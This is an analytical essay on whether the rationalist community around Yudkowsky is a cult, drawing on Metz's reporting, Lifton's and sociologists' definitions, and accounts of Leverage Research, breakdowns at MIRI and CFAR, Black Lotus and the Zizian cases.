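The article annoyed people for opposite reasons. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, thought it too kind and complained that it never mentioned the Zizians, a violent breakaway group that the *Times* had covered thoroughly a month earlier. SFist also wondered whether a rationalist in need of good publicity knew someone high up at the paper. That seems unlikely, given the quotation from Epstein. The complaint about the Zizians is justified, because a reporter who asks an expert whether a group is a cult should at least tell readers that people have died around one of its offshoots.

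Zack Davis thought it too harsh, or at least too simple. Davis has known the community since 2008 and is now one of its angrier members, if he is still a member. He had been talking to Metz for months for a book that, as Davis understood it, would explain how a little-known ideology came to motivate the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The book was still in progress in October 2025, so the best guide to Metz's thinking is the emails and transcript that Davis published.

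### Why Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil?

On August 20, 2025, Davis sent Metz a long email arguing that the comparison with religion doesn't explain why people came to fear AI. Kurzweil had promised immortality and superintelligence to a wide audience. If people in Silicon Valley were looking for a religion, Davis argued, Kurzweil's was the better candidate, yet it was Yudkowsky who inspired a movement. Davis didn't think Yudkowsky had that much more charisma. He thought people used to science and technology had read Yudkowsky's arguments and found them credible as a literal description of the world.

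Davis had made the comparison himself in 2005, when he was 17, writing in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were much like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. He now considered this an educated person's natural but mistaken first reaction, and suspected that Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences because so many people reacted that way.

Kurzweil is a good test case, but Metz could answer it. Yudkowsky set out to gather a community, which amazed Metz when he learned of it, and a man who does that will probably end up with more followers than one who writes bestsellers. Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI under its old name, later told Metz that demand for apocalyptic warnings grows faster than credit for correct predictions, so Kurzweil faded although many of his forecasts came true. Neither explanation requires Yudkowsky's arguments to be good. Still, Davis is surely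 right that anyone explaining why engineers believed an argument has to say what the argument was.

The rest of the email was about probability. In a 2021 podcast Metz had said of the future that "because we don't know, we can make any claim we want". Davis replied that weather forecasters don't know the future either, but if it rains on most of the days they call 70 percent likely to be sunny, we can tell they are bad at their job. He thought people could put probabilities on events that had never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, and that *Times* readers who follow sports betting would understand this.

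He also objected to how Metz had waved away a case for AGI arriving soon by calling it "an argument". Metz distrusted trendlines because they sometimes slow down or stop. Davis pointed out that this was an argument too, and that Yudkowsky had used a similar one against people who expected AI to improve gradually. (The trendlines have held up so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.)

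Metz answered the next morning. He said that Davis had explained his position well and that he wanted to explain it to others, but that "there are other positions that others take", which were also worth representing. The reply was polite, and reasonable for a newspaper reporter, but it didn't answer Davis's objection. Davis wanted Metz to find out whether the reasoning was sound, which Metz couldn't do by collecting positions. Davis hadn't asked for more space than the other side.

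### Bricks and cults

They met for the interview on October 2 in a coffee shop, with Vassar. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, joined them later. Vassar suspected Metz of saying "I get it" to avoid revealing whether he understood, and set up chatbots to referee. At one point Vassar suggested moving somewhere better for yelling.

Metz compared the risk from AI to the risk that a brick would fall on his head and kill him when he left his house, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that day. According to the transcript Davis published, Taylor tried to estimate it as the chance that a superintelligence would arrive that day, multiplied by the chance that it would kill him. If it arrives on a random day in the next hundred years, the first number is about 1 in 36,500. Vassar said that was still far more likely than dying in a car that day.

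Metz objected that bricks exist and this AI was hypothetical. Davis answered that a brick falling just as Metz stepped outside was hypothetical too. Metz had good reason to distrust the number, since a machine nobody has built is much less likely to appear this afternoon than in thirty years, and Taylor admitted that her assumption wasn't quite right. But that is a reason to improve the estimate, and Metz seemed to doubt that anyone could make one at all.

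Metz did better when he asked about people. He had read Davis's diary from 2008, which described readers of Overcoming Bias gathering at a group house after a meetup. The blog's essays were about rational thinking, but Metz noticed that these readers talked about whether AI would kill them. He asked if this was because they were already following Yudkowsky, and Davis and Taylor both thought so. Taylor added that LessWrong's early ban on discussing AI risk had been "kind of a nice strategy", because it made Yudkowsky seem less intent on spreading his own views. Yudkowsky expected people who learned to think better to end up agreeing with him. Chivers had told much the same story, but Metz had a private diary from the time and two insiders willing to explain how it worked.

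Metz also complained, with some justice, that rationalists compare themselves to a religion all the time but get upset when he quotes an outsider doing it. Taylor said that a religious group, unlike the rationalists, doesn't offer to defend its beliefs from accepted scientific premises. Davis said you could read the Sequences and check whether they appeal to experiments or to divine revelation. Metz replied that readers found parts of them almost mystical and argued over what they meant, and Davis conceded that such arguments were like religion.

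Davis then gave Metz a more quotable line than Epstein's. He said he was afraid Metz would write only about weird people forming a "doomsday cult" and pulling the strings in Silicon Valley, and added, "That part is true." Metz asked him three times why it had become a doomsday cult. Vassar protested, but Davis admitted that the words were his, though with many qualifiers. Davis was angry largely because the rationalists had stopped welcoming criticism. LessWrong's moderators, for instance, had recently banned one of the site's sharpest commenters. That would be a serious failing in a community founded on argument, but a reader who met the phrase "doomsday cult" in Metz's book without this background would probably imagine something much worse.

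Metz said that hardly a day passed without somebody telling him they wouldn't talk to him, which he called "cult-like behavior." It usually isn't, because people who believe that a reporter treated their friend badly have an ordinary reason to avoid him. It would be more worrying if members punished anyone who did talk. Davis said that people who had supported his work criticized him for speaking to Metz, which is a mild form of that pressure. Davis kept speaking to Metz and put the transcript online.

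### Claims to check or facts about the believers

Chivers and Silver mainly tried to work out how likely the fear of AI was to be correct. Metz mainly tried to explain why people held it, by looking at their leader, their history and their needs. Roose, whose mother was a sociologist, did some of both. He described the believers as a sociologist might, and ended up worried himself.

Chivers and Silver's approach is better for learning about AI, but whether the community is a cult is a question about the believers. Metz asked what about the community pushed some people to extremes, and Taylor described 2016 and 2017, when people around her talked as if they had to modify their own minds to carry out a special mission to save the world. A leading figure told her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. She thought people believed this less by the time she spoke to Metz.

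It is one person's memory, and what it describes falls well short of coercion. But Taylor had worked at MIRI and left, and Chivers's book has little from people like her. Many rationalists refuse to speak to Metz, and he got this answer partly because those who did speak to him had already fallen out with the community. Chivers had good access to the people at its center.

Neither reporter made much progress with Yudkowsky, the founder. Metz emailed Davis on September 2 to say that he was writing a profile of Yudkowsky for the *Times* and wanted help checking facts. The *Times* then gave the story to Roose. Davis suspected this was because Yudkowsky was willing to talk to Roose but not to Metz. When Davis asked Metz whether that was the reason, he declined to comment.

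## Whether strange beliefs or control over members make a cult

Greg Epstein thought the rationalists came close to being a cult because of how much money and how many lives their ideas could affect. Chivers considered whether they did the things that make people afraid of cults, and thought they didn't. The two men could agree on every fact about Berkeley and still disagree, because they define "cult" differently. Scholars were arguing over the definition long before there were any rationalists, and they still don't agree on one.

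### Lifton's eight criteria

The best-known checklist comes from a psychiatrist who studied "brainwashing" in Communist China. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, described eight features of the programs that remade people's beliefs there, and offered them as a way to judge any other environment. On the evidence that Chivers and the critics report, the wider rationalist community meets none of the eight in full:

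| Criterion | What it means | Rationalist community |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and say | Not met |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose | Partly met |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for a perfection nobody reaches, and feel guilt and shame | Partly met |
| Cult of confession | Members must expose their private thoughts to the group | Not met |
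| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine, which claims scientific certainty | Partly met |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases put a stop to thinking | Partly met |
| Doctrine over person | The theory overrides what members feel and remember | Partly met |
| Dispensing of existence | Only believers have a right to exist | Not met |

Lifton thought everything else depended on milieu control, meaning control over members' communication, and the case that the rationalists are a cult is weakest on this point. They argue in public on a free website and read many outside writers. Some warned each other about Chivers, but others talked to him anyway.

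The rationalists do have a higher purpose, which is to save everyone from AI. Jessica Taylor remembers hearing that humanity had no chance without Yudkowsky personally, which is close to what Lifton meant by people who believe history has chosen them. But the staged experiences Lifton described are missing. When Anna Salamon led Chivers through an exercise that brought him to tears, he knew which exercise it was, and he later printed every step of it.

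The guilt is real too. Brennan describes people who are acutely aware that their ADHD or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction, and who would do anything to fix it. But Lifton's totalists assumed that people could become perfectly pure, whereas the name LessWrong implies only improvement.

Lifton used "confession" to mean admitting to crimes you hadn't committed, to an organization that claimed to own your thoughts. Rationalists admire people who admit mistakes, which is very different. Still, a verdict of "not met" may be too lenient for CFAR. Brennan says it used to sometimes blur the line between developing its lessons, managing people and giving them therapy. An employee whose boss is also something like her therapist can't easily keep her private life out of her job.

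Rationalists revere the Sequences, which claim the authority of science, but they enjoyed it when Chivers attacked their basic assumptions, which would be forbidden under a sacred science. Lifton admits that every group has some jargon. He worried about the "thought-terminating cliché", such as "bourgeois mentality", which party officials used to dismiss anyone who wanted to think for himself. Rationalists call a subject you flinch away from an "ugh field", and the phrase is meant to make you look at it. A housemate could also use it to end an argument, by telling you that you objected to the chore rota only because you had an ugh field about it.

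Doctrine over person is the hardest of Lifton's criteria to judge. The rationalists' habit of acting on any argument that convinces them can lead them to override a feeling that was right. But Chivers's exercise began with his "yuck" and tried to find out what it was about, which Lifton's totalists would not have done.

The last criterion fits the rationalists least well. Aaronson came and went as he pleased, and the AI apocalypse they fear would kill them along with everyone else.

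Lifton would not have given much weight to five partial matches. He warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading" and that many fairly moderate environments show some of the signs. He even thought that a place that came close to totalism but kept other paths open could offer people unusual intellectual and emotional depth. Many happy rationalists would probably accept that description of Berkeley.

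The results are much worse for some of the small groups. Leverage Research was an organization on the edge of the community that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. According to Brennan, its researchers lived together and mostly dated each other, and Leverage provided their meals and transport and handled their mail. In "belief reporting", they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation. Some of Leverage's research groups held sessions of up to ten hours to dig out each other's mental problems. Those groups meet the criteria for confession and doctrine over person. Other Leverage groups stayed more or less normal to the end.

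Lifton's later article *Cult Formation* (1991) associates cults with a charismatic leader and the exploitation of members, as well as with thought reform. Leverage doesn't fit this description well. The people Brennan interviewed said that no single person was to blame, and that in the worst research groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. The trainer who broke you down for six hours couldn't sleep because of her own panic attacks. A definition that requires a domineering leader would exclude those groups, even though their members suffered much as cult members do.

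### What sociologists mean by the word

Sociologists came to use "cult" to mean almost the opposite of what it means in newspapers, as the sociologist Colin Campbell explains in the entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. In 1932 Howard Becker applied the word to small groups with private, unorthodox beliefs and little organization. A few like-minded people gather around a shared interest or a charismatic teacher, and they usually move on before long.

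One standard defense of the rationalists is that they have no headquarters or membership list, and that people drift in and out. By Becker's definition, these traits make them more of a cult, but being a cult in that sense is nothing to worry about.

Few people outside sociology use the word "cult" that way, so many scholars stopped using it. Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* quotes the sociologist James Richardson, who argued in 1993 that scholars who keep using the word help people who want a "social weapon" against new and exotic religions.

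In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, Barker (2014) gives a better reason than politeness to avoid the word "cult". In ordinary speech, calling a group a cult implies that it brainwashes recruits and abuses women and children. If you want to find out whether a group does these things, you can't include them in the definition, because that assumes the answer. Barker prefers "new religious movement", which she defines as a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. She counts anything that answers ultimate questions as a religion, even if it is atheist, so the rationalists could qualify, though many of them would strongly object.

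They also have several of the traits she tells researchers to look for, though these traits don't show whether members treat each other well. Converts are more zealous than people born into a faith, but they often leave as quickly as they came. The movements that became visible in the 1970s mostly attracted young, educated, middle-class people. Outsiders tend to distrust such movements, and many have a founder with more authority over followers' lives than a pope has over Catholics. Yudkowsky doesn't fit this last trait. He doesn't run anyone's household, and he wouldn't give Chivers an interview.

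Barker also warns against confusing a movement with its leader or its ordinary members. Critics make this mistake when they treat Yudkowsky's opinions as evidence about a group house he may never have visited, and so do his defenders when they cite his lack of interest in running a cult as proof of what happens there.

Inform's *When is a Group a Cult?* shows how this works in practice. Inform is a British charity that collects information about minority religions. It accepts that they can be harmful, but it would rather report that a group's founder has a murder conviction, or that the leader is rich while the followers live in poverty, than call the group an evil cult. This is good advice for anyone writing about the rationalists. A parent whose daughter is moving to Berkeley would learn more from what the five women told Bloomberg than from a yes or no on whether the rationalists are a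 cult.

Still, "cult" is useful as a warning, and calling a bad group a minority religion may not help someone trying to get a friend out of it. Scholars argued bitterly about such questions in the academic "cult wars" of the 1970s to the 1990s. In *Scenes from the Cult Wars*, Evans (2026) recalls lecturing at Harvard on "cultic social dynamics" among users of psychedelics while Gordon Melton, the leading critic of the idea of brainwashing, sat in the front row. Evans thinks the cult wars are in danger of starting again.

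### The cultic milieu

In 1972, Campbell introduced the idea of a "cultic milieu", which consists of all the beliefs that respectable society rejects, the people who hold them, and the magazines, lectures and meetings that spread them. His examples include faith healing, spiritualism and lost civilizations. Individual cults form in this milieu and dissolve back into it.

The people in it are seekers. In a 1965 paper, "Becoming a World-Saver", the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark had described seekers as "floundering among religious alternatives". Campbell thought this unfair, because a seeker sees some truth in every doctrine and experiences each move to a new one as progress.

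In 2022 Brennan applied the idea to the rationalists. Brennan had long wondered why people with so much training in clear thinking kept becoming traditional Catholics, getting into chakras, joining the alt-right or trying to summon demons. Brennan thought the rationalist community was mostly outside the cultic milieu, because its members read economists and historians rather than experts on UFOs, but that they had the same type of personality as people inside it. They distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves, and like knowing secrets. People like that are drawn to ideas that society has rejected, whether or not the ideas are correct.

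This simple explanation accounts for the half-dozen strange groups without requiring anybody to have planned them, and it allows that the rationalists could be right about AI and wrong about demons for the same reason. It is hard to test, though, since almost any odd conversion would seem to confirm it. One possible test is coming up. If rationalists like the fear of AI because it is disreputable, they should lose interest as it becomes respectable.

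Campbell's theory is also about who joins, and it explains little about what happens to them afterward. In the milieu he describes, people are always leaving one group for another, which they couldn't do if the groups had much control over them.

### Belief, density or control

Strange belief is a poor test of whether a group is a cult, because a group could pass or fail it depending on what outsiders believe. The rationalists would have been a cult in 2005, when hardly anyone else feared AI, and would have become less of one as other people came to agree with them, even though their own views hadn't changed. The test would also make a large part of the AI industry members of the cult, since Jacob Coxon insisted in the resignation note that Duncan quotes that AI developers' own fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt".

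Social density is a better test, with mixed results. Scott Alexander once scored communities out of ten for how thoroughly they had built a separate life around their own values. The Amish got 10, cults and communes 9.5, serious Christians 6, and the rationalists 5, the same as the LGBTQ community. Alexander lives on a street with five other rationalist families and a tiny rationalist school, and the Bay Area community has its own holidays, dating sites and choir. His scores are one member's impressions, and they average over people who live very differently. Somebody in Toronto who just reads the blogs would score close to zero, while a researcher who rents a room from a colleague might score as high as the communes.

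The third test is coercive control. Yudkowsky used this test in the Sequences, where he wrote that real cults deprive recruits of sleep, take their savings and starve them for disobedience. Nobody has shown that the rationalist community as a whole does any of this. Some small groups did control people, sometimes skillfully. Brent Dill led one of them, Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan reports that when a follower objected to something Dill had done, he would ask several others to talk to the objector but send only the one who agreed with him, even if three had told him he was in the wrong.

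Control is the best of these tests because it is what people fear when a relative joins a cult. But most of the people Brennan interviewed stressed that in their case the beliefs were the main problem, whereas scholars often treat a bad group's beliefs as excuses for what the leader wanted anyway. One former member of Black Lotus thought Dill's teaching that everyone is selfish and lying about it did more lasting harm than anything else in the camp. A man accused of a murder connected with the Zizians seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog.

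Beliefs can do terrible damage even when nobody controls the people who hold them. That is a good reason to argue with dangerous ideas, but it doesn't justify calling everyone who holds them a cult, because someone writing a blog alone has no group to escape from.

### A member goes through the checklist

After Metz's article appeared in August 2025, a member posted a long defense on LessWrong. The writer searched Google for the warning signs of a cult and worked through the ten items on the first list that came up. Only the item about followers never feeling good enough seemed to apply. The writer knew rationalists who felt guilty for not being rational enough, and sometimes felt the same guilt.

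Several of the other answers are strong because outsiders can check them. The community has no leadership that members must obey. The effective altruists once ran a contest with cash prizes for the best criticism of their movement, and it is hard to imagine many charities doing that. People who decide that the rationalists' project was a mistake call themselves "post-rationalists", and according to the post they mostly keep their friends. The writer also asked readers to compare the rationalists with other communities of thousands of people over twenty years, since something bad would have happened to somebody in any of them.

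The answers about abuse are much weaker. The writer asks whether there is a pattern of it, whether anyone has covered it up, and whether victims suffer for speaking out, and confidently answers no each time. But the women who spoke to Bloomberg said they had often suffered socially and professionally. The writer also seems to have misread the item on whether books or articles document abuses by the group, answering that rationalists don't dwell on the abuse they get from critics. Such articles exist, and Brennan's was published that same month. On a fair reading, the score is at least two out of ten.

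A commenter made a more basic objection by going through the list again from the viewpoint of a loyal Mormon. Such a member could answer that the leaders are accountable because members hold votes of confidence every year, and that the church allows questions and even has a guide to help young people ask them. The commenter argued that if the view from inside can clear the rationalists of being a cult, it can clear almost any group, so it proves "way too much". Another commenter, who had grown up in what they called a medium-strength cult, added that its missionaries learned to listen to people's doubts without ever having any of their own.

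This is a serious problem for the post, and for Chivers, who got much of his evidence about life in the community from contented members. Their testimony is weak evidence, but what it suggests may still be true. The parody also differs from the rationalist's answers on whether anyone can have a good reason to leave. The imaginary Mormon says nobody can, because the church has the truth, whereas the rationalist had said that people can. So that question, at least, could still tell the two groups apart.

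A better version of the exercise would ask about events instead of attitudes, such as who can evict a member from a group house and what happened to the last person who complained about a boss. Insiders can slant these answers too, but former housemates and old emails can contradict them.

### Would being right about AI clear them?

In 2019 Chivers thought the danger from AI had a small but not negligible probability, and he continued to have doubts. In an interview after his book came out, he wondered whether AI risk was a case of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a mugger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times the money. You refuse, so he keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing it over a good bet in theory. Chivers still thought it was good that some people worked on the problem.

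By January 2022 he sounded a little firmer. He told Clearer Thinking that each step of the argument was hard to dispute: computers follow instructions literally, AI is getting more powerful, and people will put it in charge of important things. He expected human-level AI in his own lifetime or his children's. He admired the rationalists for following the argument to its end when other people stopped because it felt like science fiction, but he acknowledged that AI might turn out fine for some reason nobody had foreseen.

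Chivers got his book deal because an AI program could win at Go. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Politicians have started asking, as the rationalists do, whether AI endangers humanity. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went to Silicon Valley to ask AI experts this question. The people he met included Yudkowsky, who according to Gyges is advising him on policy.

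None of this proves that AI will kill anyone's children, and intelligent people still dispute that it will. Steven Pinker, whom Aaronson once listed among Scott Alexander's admirers, spent the fall of 2026 arguing with Alexander about it. Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and said he had proposed a debate. Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

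Suppose that one side eventually wins. That would settle much less about the cult question than either might hope:

| | Coerces its members | Doesn't coerce its members |
|---|---|---|
| Right about AI | Warned the world correctly and mistreated its own people | Odd people who saw the danger early |
| Wrong about AI | The doomsday cult of popular imagination | Odd people who worried about nothing |

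News about AI can change how strange the rationalists' beliefs look, and so their row in this table, but not their column, which depends on how much control they have over members. Even if a machine tried to take over the world tomorrow, that would not change how afraid a woman had been to leave her group house. Gyges makes the reverse mistake by going from "sex cult" to "These people shouldn't make policy". Poole saw in 2019 that people who behave badly at home can still be right about AI.

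Accuracy does matter when people treat a strange belief as evidence of a cult. Many people suspect a cult because they can't see why anyone would believe such a thing without pressure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 percent of coercive groups preach a coming catastrophe and only 10 percent of harmless groups do. Learning that a group preaches one should then multiply your odds that it is coercive by nine. But if there is good public evidence for the catastrophe, many harmless groups will preach it too. If half of them do, the same discovery multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Worry about AI therefore becomes weaker evidence of coercion as the case for worrying gets stronger.

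This helps today's newcomers more than the founders, who believed in the danger when there was less evidence for it. The founders can claim to have reasoned well, and if the danger is real they deserve credit for that. But Brennan points out that the clearest cases of rationalists being right, such as the early warnings about COVID-19 and AI, concern events in the outside world rather than human nature. Judging such events well doesn't guarantee that they know how to run a household.

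Being right could even make coercion easier. Several of Brennan's interviewees blamed the habit of judging every act by its consequences, because a big enough disaster can justify almost anything. Dill persuaded some of his followers that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so any sacrifice to cheer him up was justified. That argument was bad because its premise was false. A housemate who says you will endanger the world by moving out is much harder to ignore when the world may really be in danger.

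## What came out later, and whether the reporting could have found it

At the end of 2018, some of the staff of Leverage Research were trying to protect their minds from each other's demons. Chivers's book was published on June 13, 2019. Seventeen days later, in an apartment building in Oakland, Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, told the staff that the organization "had ceased to fulfill its function". He cried as he took their photographs down from the wall.

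Nobody described this publicly in any detail until October 2021. Accounts of other groups followed, and by early 2025 reporters were linking one violent offshoot of the community to six deaths. Chivers can't be blamed for leaving out later events, but a good deal had already happened by the time he published, some of it a few miles from Berkeley.

### Leverage while Chivers was writing

The fullest history of Leverage is Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, which she published in July 2026 after professional fact-checkers reviewed it. Anders, a philosopher, started Leverage in 2011 because he thought a lack of insight into human behavior was holding back efforts to fix the world. The group hosted the first effective altruism conference in its own house in 2013, and its early funders included Peter Thiel and the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn, so it was not obscure.

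Leverage's staff studied psychology by practicing it on themselves and each other. Recruiters read candidates a list of possible side effects, including shaking, severe depression and paranoia. James Dama, a physicist who moved into the building in 2017, sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls, and colleagues assured him this was normal. Leverage's leaders controlled the buildings where many members lived, and foreign members needed their jobs to keep their visas.

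That year the researchers took up "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. On July 4, 2018, Emily Crotteau called a meeting about its side effects, and colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes to her list. She wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to "monopolize" bodywork.

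What members call the Intention War happened a few months later. Some members believed that harmful mental "objects" could pass from one person to another like germs. Colleagues told one researcher, Tee Barnett, that he was spreading them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left his research group. At least one member could say no, then, but a worried parent would still want to know that colleagues had asked him to give up a friend for the group's safety.

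Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, made much of this public in an essay in October 2021. She wrote that she had prayed for hours most nights, for months, to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues, and that she had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Former colleagues told Laurenson they supported her, but many thought she had been inaccurate about other people. One who had been in her working group said many of her specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Curzi also believed at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". The person she most likely meant denies it, and Laurenson found little evidence of any psychotic breaks at Leverage.

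Anders held an internal inquiry, which in 2022 attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of a complex and emotionally intense project. Crotteau and Dama, who took part, say it "whitewashed" what happened. Leverage Research, which Anders still runs and which is now much smaller, has tacitly accepted some of the criticism. It says it now has set working hours, clear lines of responsibility, and a separation between work and personal life.

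A reporter who visited in 2016 might have been charmed. Members sang sea shanties, put on plays and went to Denny's at two in the morning, and Crotteau remembers the early years as idyllic. They also looked for signs that they were becoming a cult and, as a precaution, repeatedly watched a YouTube video called "How to Start a Cult." If a visitor had asked whether they worried about becoming one, they could have given a thoughtful, honest and completely reassuring answer.

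### A breakdown the month after the book deal

Jessica Taylor, who later spoke to Cade Metz, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She had written little about it because she was afraid to, and Curzi's essay made writing about it easier. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she argued that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around those two organizations, which were much closer to the center of the community.

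In October 2017, a month after Chivers sold his book, Taylor had a psychotic break. She had taken psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent a week or two in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She knew of at least three other people in the same social circle who had ended up in psychiatric institutions.

Taylor thought the atmosphere at work had shaped her delusions. MIRI's leaders had come to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon, and they became secretive, telling researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because discussing it might bring the danger closer. She wrote that she had spent more than a year treating a blog post as something that could help destroy the world, so it was hardly surprising that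 she came to think her own thoughts could destroy it.

She also described "debugging", in which people looked for the psychological causes of each other's faults and tried to remove them. Anna Salamon, then the head of CFAR, did much of this, and a friend of Taylor's said that every conversation with Salamon turned into a debugging session. Chivers had cried during a similar exercise with Salamon and found it moving, but he could fly home afterward, while a CFAR employee would have to see her at work the next morning. Salamon told Taylor that some people hoped to remake themselves, but that the community usually accepted those who didn't.

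Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, disputed Taylor's explanation in a long comment. He agreed that there had been a cluster of psychoses, but said that most, and perhaps all, of the people affected had been involved with Michael Vassar's circle or with a group around a blogger called Ziz. He accused Vassar's circle of encouraging heavy use of psychedelic drugs and paranoia about MIRI and CFAR. Alexander admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

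Readers sided with Alexander. Taylor reported in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that her post scored above 200 before he commented, and that it later fell to 61 while his comment rose to 382. Those readers may have been right about the cause, but anyone else thinking of describing a breakdown at work would have noticed how they received Taylor's post.

Taylor was less condemning than this summary may suggest. She didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google, and she thought "cult" was a poor description even of Leverage, because ordinary companies also damage their employees. She describes intense pressure, not necessarily coercion. But according to both her and Alexander, several people in a small community lost their minds at about the time Chivers began his research. He didn't need to know who was to blame in order to ask about it.

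### What people already knew

Some of this was semi-public before the book appeared. Laurenson writes that by 2018 there was gossip in the Bay Area about séances and demons at Leverage, and that a local joker called it "Peter Thiel's MKUltra", after the CIA's mind-control experiments. That year someone anonymously posted a critical review of Leverage's spending and achievements, and reported that four former interns or employees thought it resembled a cult. A journalist who read as much as Chivers did could have found that post, but only by looking for Leverage, not by reading the Sequences.

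The person who wrote the 2018 post tried for years to stay anonymous, but admitted writing it three years later in the discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. The writer had stayed at Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 and confirmed much of what Curzi said, but not the part about demons. As soon as the writer began commenting openly, they received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who wrote the post.

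The same discussion covered Black Lotus, Brent Dill's Burning Man camp. Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist". The former member who thought Dill's teaching did the most harm also mentioned violations of sexual boundaries and people being coerced into taking drugs.

CFAR's leaders knew Dill. A commenter who defended them said their stated position was that they hadn't known about the abuse, acted quickly once they found out, and had made serious mistakes before that. Another commenter alleged that people at CFAR had noticed bad things happening and tolerated them. Salamon replied that she had never regarded abuse as acceptable, but conceded that she "should've been much quicker on the uptake about Brent". If she missed the signs for some time while running an organization in the middle of the community, a visiting reporter would probably have missed them too.

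Ellen Huet's investigation for Bloomberg came out in March 2023. Here is how the cases line up with the publication of Chivers's book:

| Case | Had it happened by June 2019? | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage Research | Nearly all of it | Gossip and an anonymous post in 2018; Curzi's essay in October 2021 |
| Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR | Yes, including Taylor's in October 2017 | Taylor's account in October 2021 |
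| Black Lotus | Unclear how much | CFAR had admitted mistakes by October 2021 at the latest; Brennan's study followed in August 2025 |
| Misconduct reported by Bloomberg | Unclear how much | March 2023 |
| Deaths linked to the Zizians | No | After the book, with wide coverage from January 2025 |

As readers describe it, Chivers's discussion of the cult question covers Yudkowsky, money, polyamory and the group houses, but none of these groups.

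### The Zizians in court

The Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists, take their name from Ziz LaSota, the blogger whom Alexander mentioned. Taylor recalled that in 2019 LaSota and some friends protested in masks at a CFAR event and handed out pamphlets against CFAR and MIRI. Staff at the site called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. In the version Taylor first heard, the caller had said the protesters had a gun, which they didn't.

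Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, wrote that members had allegedly killed at least four people before January 20, 2025, when a shootout with the Border Patrol in Vermont brought the number of deaths to six. The courts are still dealing with what happened:

- Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted of killing David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in that shootout. In July 2026 the defense said there were reasons to doubt the accuracy of the officers' accounts, as Keays (2026) reported in *'Substantial concerns'*. Youngblut's lawyer also complained of having waited eighteen months for the government's evidence, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The judge held the first hearing in more than a year on September 28, said she would supervise the sharing of evidence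 herself, and set another hearing for November 23, as Keays (2026) reported in *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*.
- Maximilian Snyder is accused of murdering Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several Zizians. According to RealClearReligion's *Chatbots May Need a Cult Deprogrammer* (2026), the 24-year-old accused of cutting the 82-year-old victim's throat has pleaded not guilty.
- LaSota faces a federal gun prosecution in Maryland and will act as her own lawyer, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* on November 12.

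Chivers could not have reported any of these deaths in 2019. At most he might have noticed that some young people had broken with CFAR in anger and were reading LaSota's blog, but this would have seemed out of place in a book about AI.

### Ten people from inside the groups

Brennan's study, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, is the best attempt to explain why these groups went wrong. Brennan interviewed ten people connected to various groups, including Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and spoke to others who remembered the early community. Brennan's closeness to these people brought unusually frank answers, but it could also have made Brennan protective of them. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers have to trust Brennan's choice of quotations.

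Unlike most writing about cults, the study includes a comparison. Brennan asked people what an ordinary day was like, both in groups that went bad and in demanding groups that didn't. One person from a group that went bad remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant you would let down your comrades in the future. People from groups such as Benton House said they had learned to drive, found a first programming job, or once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

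Brennan concludes from answers like these that groups stay healthy when they do things in the outside world and get into trouble when they mostly discuss psychology, especially each other's. Programmers can check whether a program runs, but people analyzing a friend's motives have no similar way to know when they have finished, and five hours of it can make a tiny conflict feel enormous. The pattern held even within Leverage, where the team building a cryptocurrency did fairly well, while other teams recognized those that held marathon psychological debugging sessions as "cultier".

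Isolation made things worse, even without anyone planning it. Leverage's research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was happening in the others. Leverage also disliked firing people, so it moved those who were being hurt, or were hurting others, from group to group. Other rationalists unintentionally added to the problem. Leverage's members got tired of defending their employer at parties and stopped going, so they lost touch with people who might have told them that something was wrong.

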